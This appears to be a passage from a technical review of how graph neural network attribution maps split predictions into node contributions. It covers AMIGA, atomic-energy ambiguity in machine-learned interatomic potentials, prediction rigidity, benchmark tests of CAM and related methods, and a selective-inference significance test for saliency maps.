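Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a replacement called AMIGA. It first searches the training graphs for motifs, small connected patterns of three to five nodes that occur more often than in randomly rewired graphs. Each node $v$ then has its input features $x_v$ and a list $c_v$ recording how many copies of each motif contain it. Its score is

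$$z_v=F(x_v)+S(c_v)+A(x_v)\,B(c_v)$$

and the prediction is a constant plus the sum of these scores. The three terms are the effect of the node's features, the effect of its position in the graph, and an interaction between the two.

Here too, constants can move from one term to another without changing any prediction. AMIGA removes this freedom by requiring $F$, $S$, $A$ and $B$ to average zero over the training nodes, with every graph counting equally. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the three terms are then unique, though a different way of averaging would give different terms. The theorem divides a given node score into three parts. It doesn't prove that the predictions for whole graphs determine the node scores.

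An experiment suggests that they sometimes can. The experimenters gave AMIGA 2,000 artificial graphs whose labels were sums of known node effects plus noise, but didn't give it the effects themselves. Its three terms had root-mean-square errors of 0.088, 0.037 and 0.065, while each true effect could reach a size of about 3. For this comparison, the experimenters had to redefine zero to match the true formula. Because every graph had 12 nodes, they could move the leftover constant from the nodes to the intercept, using the same freedom as in the first proof above.

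In two further artificial tasks, the relevant nodes lay in planted house-shaped motifs. AMIGA ranked these nodes almost perfectly, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.71 and 0.45 for GNAN. But the tasks suited AMIGA, which receives motif counts as input, and GNAN hadn't learned them. GNAN's prediction error on the first task was 372, against 4.2 for AMIGA. Its poor rankings are therefore weak evidence that its method of scoring nodes is at fault.

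Both models' restrictions reduce their performance on real data. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reported that GNAN was about as accurate as black-box networks, but in the newer comparison on Mutagenicity, GNAN reached an area under the curve of 0.751 and AMIGA 0.828, while an ordinary Graph Isomorphism Network reached 0.868. AMIGA beat GNAN on eight of ten datasets.

### Atomic energies have the same problem

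This ambiguity also arises in machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a molecule or material as a sum of atomic energies. These models are usually trained on total energies and forces. *Construction of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential Under Heat Flux Regularization* (2022) notes that infinitely many sets of atomic energies give the same total, and calls this freedom an "atomic gauge".

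In *Thermal transport of glasses via machine learning driven simulations*, Pegolo and Grasselli (2024) trained four networks on the same simulated silica, changing only the random seed. The networks were about equally accurate, but their average energies for silicon and oxygen differed significantly. Silica has two oxygens for every silicon, so raising each silicon's energy by 2 and lowering each oxygen's by 1 leaves every total unchanged.

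Physicists can often work around this ambiguity by using only quantities that don't depend on the split. According to *The nuts and bolts of gauge invariance of heat transport* (2025), adding a constant to the energy of every atom of one element leaves both the forces and the thermal conductivity unchanged. This approach doesn't work for a map of node contributions, because the map is itself one of the possible splits.

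### Measuring how firmly the data fix a split

Some atomic energies are much less arbitrary than others. Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*, introduced a measure of this, the local prediction rigidity. They force the model to change its prediction for one atom by $\epsilon$, let all the weights readjust, and see how much the training loss $\mathcal L$ rises:

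$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{LPR}\;\epsilon^2$$

A low rigidity means that other atoms can absorb the change at almost no cost. For a linear model, the value is

$$\mathrm{LPR}_k=\frac{1}{x_k\,C^{-1}x_k^{\mathsf T}},\qquad C=X^{\mathsf T}X$$

where $x_k$ holds the features of atom $k$, and each row of $X$ is the sum of the atomic features in one training structure. The formula contains no energies, so the rigidity depends only on which structures are in the training set.

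Gallium arsenide makes a good example. Suppose the model has one energy for gallium and one for arsenic, and every training structure contains equal numbers of both. Raising one energy and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, so both rigidities are zero. If the training set has one gallium–arsenic pair and one lone gallium atom, then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

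The rigidity is now 1 for gallium and 0.5 for arsenic. The lone atom determines gallium's value directly, and the pair then determines arsenic's, though less firmly.

Chong and colleagues found this pattern in models of real materials. When the training data contained only 1:1 gallium arsenide, rigidity was low for both elements. Replacing a tenth of the structures with pure gallium or pure arsenic raised it for both. For disordered carbon, adding a single diamond crystal made a clear difference. All atoms in diamond have the same surroundings, so each must receive an equal share of the total. Across ten models they trained on the same kind of data, the node contributions differed most for atoms with low rigidity.

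The follow-up paper *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry* (Chong, Bigi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the atomic features in the formula with the vectors from the network's last layer, which makes it directly relevant to graph networks with a linear head. The calculation then needs only the pooled vectors of the training graphs and the node's representation, with no retraining. In three architectures, including the message-passing networks PaiNN and MACE, retrained models again disagreed most where this rigidity was low.

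A split can have high rigidity and still be wrong. This last-layer version lets only the output weights readjust, so it can't detect when an earlier layer has moved credit between nodes, as in the second proof. Stronger regularisation can also change rigidity without adding any information about the atoms.

An arbitrary split can also make predictions worse when the model has to use one part alone. The same follow-up trained models on pairs of water molecules, with separate terms for short-range and long-range effects. When the long-range term also included nearby atoms, the data couldn't separate the two terms, and the error for single water molecules was 939 meV. Excluding nearby atoms from that term reduced the error to 7.6 meV.

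### Supervising the atomic terms

The closest parallel to MolLedger's anchors is in Shimamura and Nomura's (2026) *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*. Their model assigns an energy to each atom and each nearby pair of atoms. They compared these energies with those from Interacting Quantum Atoms (IQA), a quantum-chemical method that divides a molecule's energy in the same way.

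| Training | Force error (eV/Å) | Error in atomic energies (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary potential | 0.083 | – |
| With atomic terms, not supervised | 0.082 | 12.29 |
| With atomic terms, supervised | 0.084 | 0.22 |

Without supervision, the atomic energies were badly wrong, although the forces were as accurate as before. In one molecule, two carbons and an oxygen should have had energies of 5.7, 16.9 and 5.8 eV, but the model predicted −4.9, −5.0 and −3.3. Supervision changed these to 5.6, 16.3 and 5.9 with almost no loss of force accuracy. A much heavier penalty reduced the atomic error further, to 0.13 eV, but doubled the force error.

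They trained only the atomic energies this way and kept the pair energies for testing. The predicted pair energies had a correlation of 0.93 with the IQA values. Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic, because if the atomic energies and the total are correct, the pair energies must add up to the right amount. Dividing that amount correctly among the pairs is a real test, and a harder one than Ji's, whose test properties are closely related to the anchors. The pair energies still had an average error of 2.1 eV, and some that should have been positive were negative. IQA is itself one convention for dividing a molecule's energy, and Shimamura and Nomura note that no such division is unique without an added rule.

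## Tests of node contributions against known answers

Shimamura and Nomura could check their atomic energies because a quantum-chemical method supplied a reference value for every atom. Most graph networks have no such reference, so researchers have used substitutes. They have hidden the highlighted nodes and measured the change in the network's accuracy, planted a pattern that determines the label, taken the answer from chemistry, or set the network's weights by hand. A good score can show different things depending on the substitute.

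### Occlusion and contrast

Pope and colleagues applied CAM to molecules in 2019 without knowing the correct contribution of any node. Their network had three graph convolutional layers with 128, 256 and 512 channels, mean pooling and a softmax classifier, so its CAM maps, before clipping, split the logit exactly into node contributions. They trained it on five two-class tasks. Two tasks were to classify scene graphs, one as country or urban and the other as indoors or outdoors. The other three were to predict whether a compound crosses the blood-brain barrier (BBBP), inhibits the enzyme β-secretase (BACE) or activates the oestrogen receptor (a task from the TOX21 collection).

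They judged the maps by three measures. Fidelity is the drop in accuracy after hiding every node whose value exceeds 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other two, let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the sets of nodes that the two class maps highlight:

$$\text{contrastivity}=\frac{\text{nodes in exactly one of } m_0, m_1}{\text{nodes in } m_0 \text{ or } m_1},\qquad \text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{nodes in } m_0 \text{ or } m_1}{N}$$

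The table compares CAM with a plain gradient map, which colours each node by the size of the positive part of its gradient.

| Task | CAM: fidelity | CAM: contrastivity | CAM: sparsity | Gradient: fidelity | Gradient: contrastivity | Gradient: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country or urban | 0.25 | 99.99% | 2.8% | 0.40 | 0.02% | 11.7% |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.25 | 100% | 2.6% | 0.40 | 0.18% | 14.2% |
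| BBBP | 0.17 | 99.99% | 6.3% | 0.19 | 0.45% | 0.2% |
| BACE | 0.36 | 100% | 9.4% | 0.38 | 0.77% | 0.3% |
| TOX21 | 0.11 | 99.99% | 4.9% | 0.53 | 0.20% | 0.2% |

CAM's near-perfect contrastivity mostly follows from clipping negative scores to zero. The gradients for the two class weight vectors add up to zero, and Adam, the training algorithm Pope and colleagues used, turns opposite gradients into opposite steps. Once the learned part of the weights outweighs their random initial values, a node that scores 3 for one class scores about −3 for the other, so clipping leaves it on only one map. Contrastivity is 100% by definition when no node is on both maps.

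The sparsity figures fit this explanation. Between 91% and 97% of the nodes lie on one of the two maps, and practically none lie on both. Cutting any signed score at zero would produce the same pattern. Even if each atom were given a random sign for one class and the opposite sign for the other, the two maps would cover 100% of the atoms without overlapping.

The fidelity figures are hard to compare because the methods hide different numbers of nodes. On the molecules, the gradient maps for both classes cover more than 98% of the atoms, so the drop of 0.53 on TOX21 is roughly the drop from hiding the whole molecule. On BACE, all five methods that Pope and colleagues tested scored between 0.35 and 0.38, although one of them left about half the atoms blank on both maps. Hiding nodes also gives the network inputs unlike those it trained on, and *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*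 (2022) warns that this shift can itself distort fidelity.

Pope and colleagues also counted which connected groups of atoms the maps highlighted most often. The top groups included amides, sulfonamides and aromatic structures, all of which a chemist would recognise. The researchers left it to future experiments to establish whether these groups cause the properties in question.

### Planted motifs

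If experimenters choose the rule behind the labels, they know which atoms should matter. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) labelled drug-like molecules by whether they contained certain motifs. The four rules required a benzene ring; a fluoride and a carbonyl group; an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl group; and an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. For rules with two motifs, they balanced the data so that equal numbers of molecules had both, only the first, only the second, or neither, which stops a network from succeeding by finding just one.

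They scored each map by its area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random atom in the motif scores higher than a random atom outside it. If a molecule had two copies of a motif, a map could get a perfect score by highlighting either copy or both.

For each combination of architecture, attribution method and task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained 195 configurations and kept the top 10% by test performance, all of which scored above 95%. CAM and integrated gradients identified the motifs most accurately across tasks and architectures, and their accuracy varied least between configurations. The best pairing was CAM with a graph convolutional network. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* also found this architecture the easiest to explain. Results varied widely for Graph Nets, which keep an extra vector for the whole graph. Sanchez-Lengeling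 and colleagues suggest that this vector can hold information about particular nodes, which a node map can't show.

Part of CAM's lead may come from the networks it ran on. The paper's version of Grad-CAM at the last layer works like HiResCAM. With sum pooling and a linear head, its scores equal CAM's, so the two methods should rank the atoms identically. Since the paper reports CAM as more accurate, the two methods probably ran on networks with different readouts.

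AUROC also depends only on how the atoms are ranked, so it can't detect an arbitrary zero point or show whether an atom counted for or against the class. In one of their tasks, networks predicted a molecule's total Crippen score, which is a sum of fixed atom values. The right answer is therefore a number for every atom, but the atom contributions were again scored only by rank, using a rank correlation.

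One of two further experiments that deliberately damaged the training data shuffled the labels of anything from none to all of the training molecules. If a map is useful, its accuracy in locating the motif should fall as the network gets worse at predicting the motif. Of all the methods, CAM showed the closest relationship between the two. This rules out the possibility that CAM highlights benzene rings regardless of what the network has learned. In another control, maps of networks with random weights scored at chance.

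The second experiment trained networks on data that contained a shortcut. Half of the training molecules contained neither of two motifs, P and Q. The other half all contained P, and a growing share of them also contained Q. The label depended only on P. As the share grew, the networks got worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising those with both motifs. CAM and integrated gradients increasingly highlighted both P and Q, which was a sign that the networks had come to rely on Q.

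The assumed right answer is less certain here, though. If P and Q nearly always occur together, a network that detects only Q also does well on molecules with both. A correct map of that network would highlight Q but not P, so it would get a lower score on the test.

CAM's accuracy also varied less than any other method's across 1,600 small changes that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues made to molecules without altering the motif or the predicted class. On average, the changes made no method more or less accurate.

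They also observed, but did not investigate in detail, that the maps located the motifs less accurately in later training epochs. This happened even without overfitting, and its timing was unrelated to how well the network performed on new molecules. Xuanyuan and colleagues saw a similar fall in channel interpretability with longer training. This is possibly because the training loss depends only on predictions, so further training can move credit between nodes without penalty. The version of a network with the best predictions may therefore not have the most informative map.

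### Less favourable results in chemistry

Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, reached a different ranking. They built tests at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, networks had to detect a benzene ring or a three-membered ring. The middle level used measured toxicity, and the right answers were the fragments that chemists already treat as warning signs (46 for mutations and 12 for liver damage). The hardest used "property cliffs", pairs of similar molecules with very different properties, where the right answer is the part that differs.

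Integrated gradients and gradient times input generally did best, and Rao and colleagues don't recommend CAM. The two rankings can both be right, because Rao and colleagues tested four architectures but no graph convolutional network, the architecture on which CAM had done best. They also did not tune their networks, while Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues kept only the best tenth of theirs.

The harder levels depend heavily on whether the network has learned the task. On liver damage, a three-class task, the networks' accuracy was between 38% and 43%, while always giving the most common answer would be right for about 39% of the compounds in the full dataset. Yet the maps identified the warning fragments with an accuracy between 0.84 and 0.94. These high figures are weak evidence that the maps are faithful, because a network that can barely predict liver damage can't have learned much for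 a map to explain. If the fragments cover few atoms, a map can score well just by leaving most atoms blank.

The maps mostly failed on property cliffs, with F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.29. The networks also predicted the properties poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.62 on one of the two datasets, and Rao and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the failure. Chemists therefore have reason to be cautious about using such maps on real data, but the result doesn't show whether the low F1 scores came from the mapping method or from the networks.

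A method's rank can change from one task to the next, even on simple motifs. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* compared Grad-CAM with seven other explanation methods and a random one. The table gives Grad-CAM's agreement with the known motif (higher is better) and its unfaithfulness to the network (lower is better).

| Dataset | Agreement: random | Agreement: Grad-CAM | Agreement: best method | Unfaithfulness: random | Unfaithfulness: Grad-CAM | Unfaithfulness: best method |
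|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.590 | 0.672 | 0.443 |
| Benzene | 0.108 | 0.291 | 0.371 | 0.513 | 0.551 | 0.182 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.087 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.174 |

Grad-CAM agreed best with the motif on MUTAG, came second on benzene, and did far worse than chance on the fluoride and carbonyl dataset. It was the least faithful method on all three datasets, even MUTAG, so at least one of the two measures, agreement with the motif or faithfulness, must be a poor test of whether a map is correct.

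Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction*, used pharmacophores from drug design as a more demanding known answer. A pharmacophore is a spatial arrangement of the features a molecule needs to bind to a protein, such as aromatic rings and atoms that form hydrogen bonds. They built one for each of three proteins that breast cancer drugs target (CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6), and labelled a molecule positive if it matched the protein's pharmacophore. Their PharmacoScore is the AUROC for ranking the pharmacophore's atoms above the others. They tested Grad-CAM, but not plain CAM, along with plain gradients and several methods for models without graphs.

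| | CDK2 | CDK4 | CDK6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PharmacoScore, Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| PharmacoScore, marking every aromatic atom | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Network's AUROC on ordinary test molecules | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Network's AUROC with decoys | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Grad-CAM did no better than chance, or only slightly better, and lost to a rule that marks every aromatic atom without using the network. It may have scored poorly because the network could hardly tell matching molecules from the decoys (last row), which are copies with a small change that breaks the pharmacophore, such as a different distance between two rings. The network had therefore not learned the pharmacophore, so an accurate map of its reasoning would not highlight one. Its input also lacked the three-dimensional positions on which a pharmacophore depends.

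Sułek and colleagues also suspect that CAM itself is at fault, because after several rounds of message passing the final node vectors may be too similar to give a meaningful signal. This is plausible, but their results can't confirm it, because a network that never learned the pharmacophore would produce low scores even if CAM worked correctly.

### When the network doesn't use the motif

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made the general version of this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Even though a planted motif determines the label, a trained network may not use it. They built three test tasks, called infection, community and saturation. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), they tried five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and GNNExplainer but not CAM.

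*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists several ways in which the planted answer can mislead, one of which involves the bias. Suppose every graph contains either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes, and the network must tell which. It could learn a log-odds for "house" that starts from a bias of −3 and rises by 1.2 for each of the house's five nodes. A graph with a house gets +3. A graph with a ring stays at −3 and is also classified correctly, but its nodes contribute nothing. A contribution map that leaves the ring blank is therefore correct, but a test that uses the ring as the known answer marks it as a failure.

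*DT+GNN* (2022) found a trained model that behaves this way. The model is a graph network made of decision trees, so its rules can be inspected. It had learned to recognize houses and treated rings as "not houses", and its explanations matched the planted answer for houses but not for rings.

The same problem may affect the pharmacophore results. About 92% of the CDK4 molecules and 94% of the CDK6 molecules matched the pharmacophore, so a network could predict a match by default and detect only signs of a mismatch.

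A network may also need only part of a motif. A house, unlike a ring of five nodes, contains a triangle, so the triangle's three nodes are enough to tell the two motifs apart. If a network uses only the triangle, a map that highlights only those nodes is correct, yet its overlap with the planted answer is only 3/5. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* reports that several popular datasets contain a smaller sufficient pattern like this.

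A high score can be as misleading as a low one. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) describes a dataset in which experimenters can make each motif tend to occur with a particular type of background graph. A network trained on the biased version can use the background instead of the motif. PGExplainer, a method that learns to score edges, produced much the same explanations for the biased network as for an unbiased one. It scored well on the usual test because its explanations closely matched the motifs, even though it had missed the bias.

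Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' results hold up against some of these objections. Their networks predicted well, so weak training is unlikely to be a problem. Their experiments with shuffled labels and random weights show that the CAM maps depended on what the networks had learned. But a network could still have relied on a bias or on part of a motif, and the score doesn't measure how often that happened.

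### Networks with weights set by hand

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 message-passing networks and chose every weight by hand so that each network detects one chemical pattern. They tested each network on more than five million molecules without the pattern, as well as on molecules that contain it, and found no errors. Because the networks weren't trained, an explanation that misses the pattern's atoms can't be defended by saying that the network learned something else.

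Each layer works like a logic circuit. One channel might respond to a carbon with two hydrogens and a single bond to another carbon, and later layers combine such channels into larger pieces of the pattern. A molecule contains the pattern if all the final channels are active at the same node. Matuszek and colleagues wrote this test in two ways. With $p_i=\prod_k \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{ik})$, the readouts are

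$$r_1=\max_i\, p_i,\qquad r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1-\prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Bigr)$$

The product inside $p_i$ acts as "and" across channels. The maximum in $r_1$ and the outer product in $r_2$ both act as "or" across nodes, but $r_2$ does not select a single node and never exceeds 1.

They tested seven explanation methods, not including CAM. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 14 networks. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders, and SubgraphX searches for an influential group of connected atoms.

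| Method | Max readout ($r_1$) | Smoother readout ($r_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Gradient size | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Under the max readout, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for only one of the 14 patterns. It usually failed because the winner-takes-all rule assigns no contribution to one copy of the pattern when a molecule contains two. Under the smoother readout, it ranked them perfectly for 11 patterns. The two plain gradient methods did no better than chance with that readout, because the output had levelled off at 1, where its gradient is zero.

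The remaining errors that Matuszek and colleagues traced arise while integrated gradients scales the input features up from zero by a factor $\alpha$. One of the networks checks whether a nitrogen has four carbon neighbours. Each neighbour sends a message that multiplies three scaled quantities (the sender, the receiver and the bond), so the check has the value

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$$

This stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. Just above that point, all four carbons help raise the output, including one outside the pattern, so it receives credit. In the finished molecule, that carbon's presence makes no difference because the network has a separate route for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours. For this pattern, integrated gradients made at least one mistake in about 15% of molecules.

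For one of the patterns, Matuszek and colleagues then built another network that makes the same decisions but passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms for several extra layers. Integrated gradients had been perfect in every molecule for the original network, but it was perfect in only 7.6% for the new one, although its mean AUROC was still 0.97. So the quality of an explanation can depend on how a network computes its answers, even when two networks give the same answer for every molecule.

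CAM doesn't apply to these networks as they stand, because neither readout is linear. Any method that splits the output among the final node vectors would probably score badly on them anyway. Only the nodes where all the final channels are active affect the output, and in a molecule with one copy of the pattern, that may be a single atom. Suppose a pattern has ten atoms and a map highlights only one. That atom ranks above all the atoms outside the pattern and the other nine tie with them, so the AUROC is $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. The map would describe the last step exactly but score barely above chance, because the earlier layers had combined the information from all ten atoms into one atom's vector. PGExplainer fails partly for a similar reason. It scores each edge using the final vectors of the edge's two nodes, and for many atoms in the pattern those vectors are zero.

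A high score for CAM on trained networks therefore also suggests that the networks' final vectors kept most of the information near the atoms it came from, which the method does not guarantee.

Matuszek and colleagues advise against using their networks to rank explanation methods. The patterns contain no rings, since ordinary message passing can't detect particular rings in general, and trained networks may rarely compute anything like a logic circuit. Researchers can use the networks to prove that a given failure is possible and to trace its cause, but not to measure how common it is.

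### Could the highlighted region be noise?

Every map has some highest-scoring nodes, even if the input is pure noise. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) developed a significance test to address this in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*. They used a network with three graph convolutional layers, mean pooling and a linear head. They rescaled a CAM map to run from 0 to 1 and called nodes above 0.7 salient and those at or below 0.3 non-salient. They then tested whether the average noise-free feature value differed between the two groups.

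An ordinary test gives false positives here because the same data are used to choose the groups and to test them, a problem statisticians call double-dipping. For example, suppose a graph has 250 nodes, each with one feature drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the map follows that feature. The 25 highest nodes average about 1.75 and the 25 lowest about −1.75. The difference of 3.5 is more than 12 times its standard error, so an ordinary test would find it highly significant, even though every node's true value is zero.

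With a map of a single graph, one can't avoid the problem by choosing the region on one dataset and testing it on another. Nishino and colleagues correct for the choice instead, by comparing the observed difference only with other noise that would have led the map to choose the same two groups. Let $T$ be the difference divided by its standard error. They hold everything else about the input fixed and vary $T$, which moves the input along a straight line. Then they find the set $\mathcal Z$ of values for which CAM still picks the same groups. The corrected p-value is

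$$p=\Pr\bigl(|T|>|T_{\text{obs}}|\ \big|\ T\in\mathcal Z\bigr)$$

where $T$ follows a standard normal distribution if there is no true difference.

For example, suppose the observed value is 3.2 and the map would produce these groups only if $T$ exceeded 3. The ordinary p-value is about 0.001. The corrected p-value is the chance that $T$ exceeds 3.2 given that it already exceeds 3, about 0.51. The result is no longer surprising because the selection guaranteed a large difference.

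The set $\mathcal Z$ is normally hard to find for a neural network, but it is manageable here because a ReLU network followed by CAM is piecewise linear. Each node's score is linear within each segment of the line, so solving simple inequalities gives the points where the score crosses a threshold.

Nishino and colleagues ran simulations with no true signal, using 1,000 random graphs per setting. The corrected test kept false positives at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test exceeded that level. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible choices, had almost no false positives, but only because it hardly ever detects anything. Each node can be salient, non-salient or neither, so $n$ nodes allow $3^n$ choices. Even with 32 nodes, the ordinary p-value would have to be below about $3\times10^{-17}$ to count as significant. When a true signal was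 added, the corrected test detected it more often than the other valid tests at every signal strength tried.

They also applied it to recordings of electrical brain activity from 55 people who looked for targets in rapid sequences of images. Seeing a target produces a known rise in voltage. They treated each tenth of a second at each of 28 sensors as a node, which gives 280 nodes per recording. In their examples, the corrected p-values were small for recordings made after a target and large for those made after other images, where the ordinary test gave misleadingly small values.

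The guarantee holds however badly the network was trained. A significant result shows that the input differs between the bright and dim parts of the map. That could be true even if the network predicts poorly, so it doesn't show that the network relied on the region. A large p-value doesn't show that the region is irrelevant either, since a network may respond to a signal's shape rather than its average.

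The test suits noisy measurements, such as the brain scans that Arslan and colleagues mapped, better than it suits molecules. A molecule's list of atoms and bonds contains no measurement noise. Also, if the only features are a one-hot code for each atom's element, every atom's features add up to 1, so the difference the test measures is always zero.
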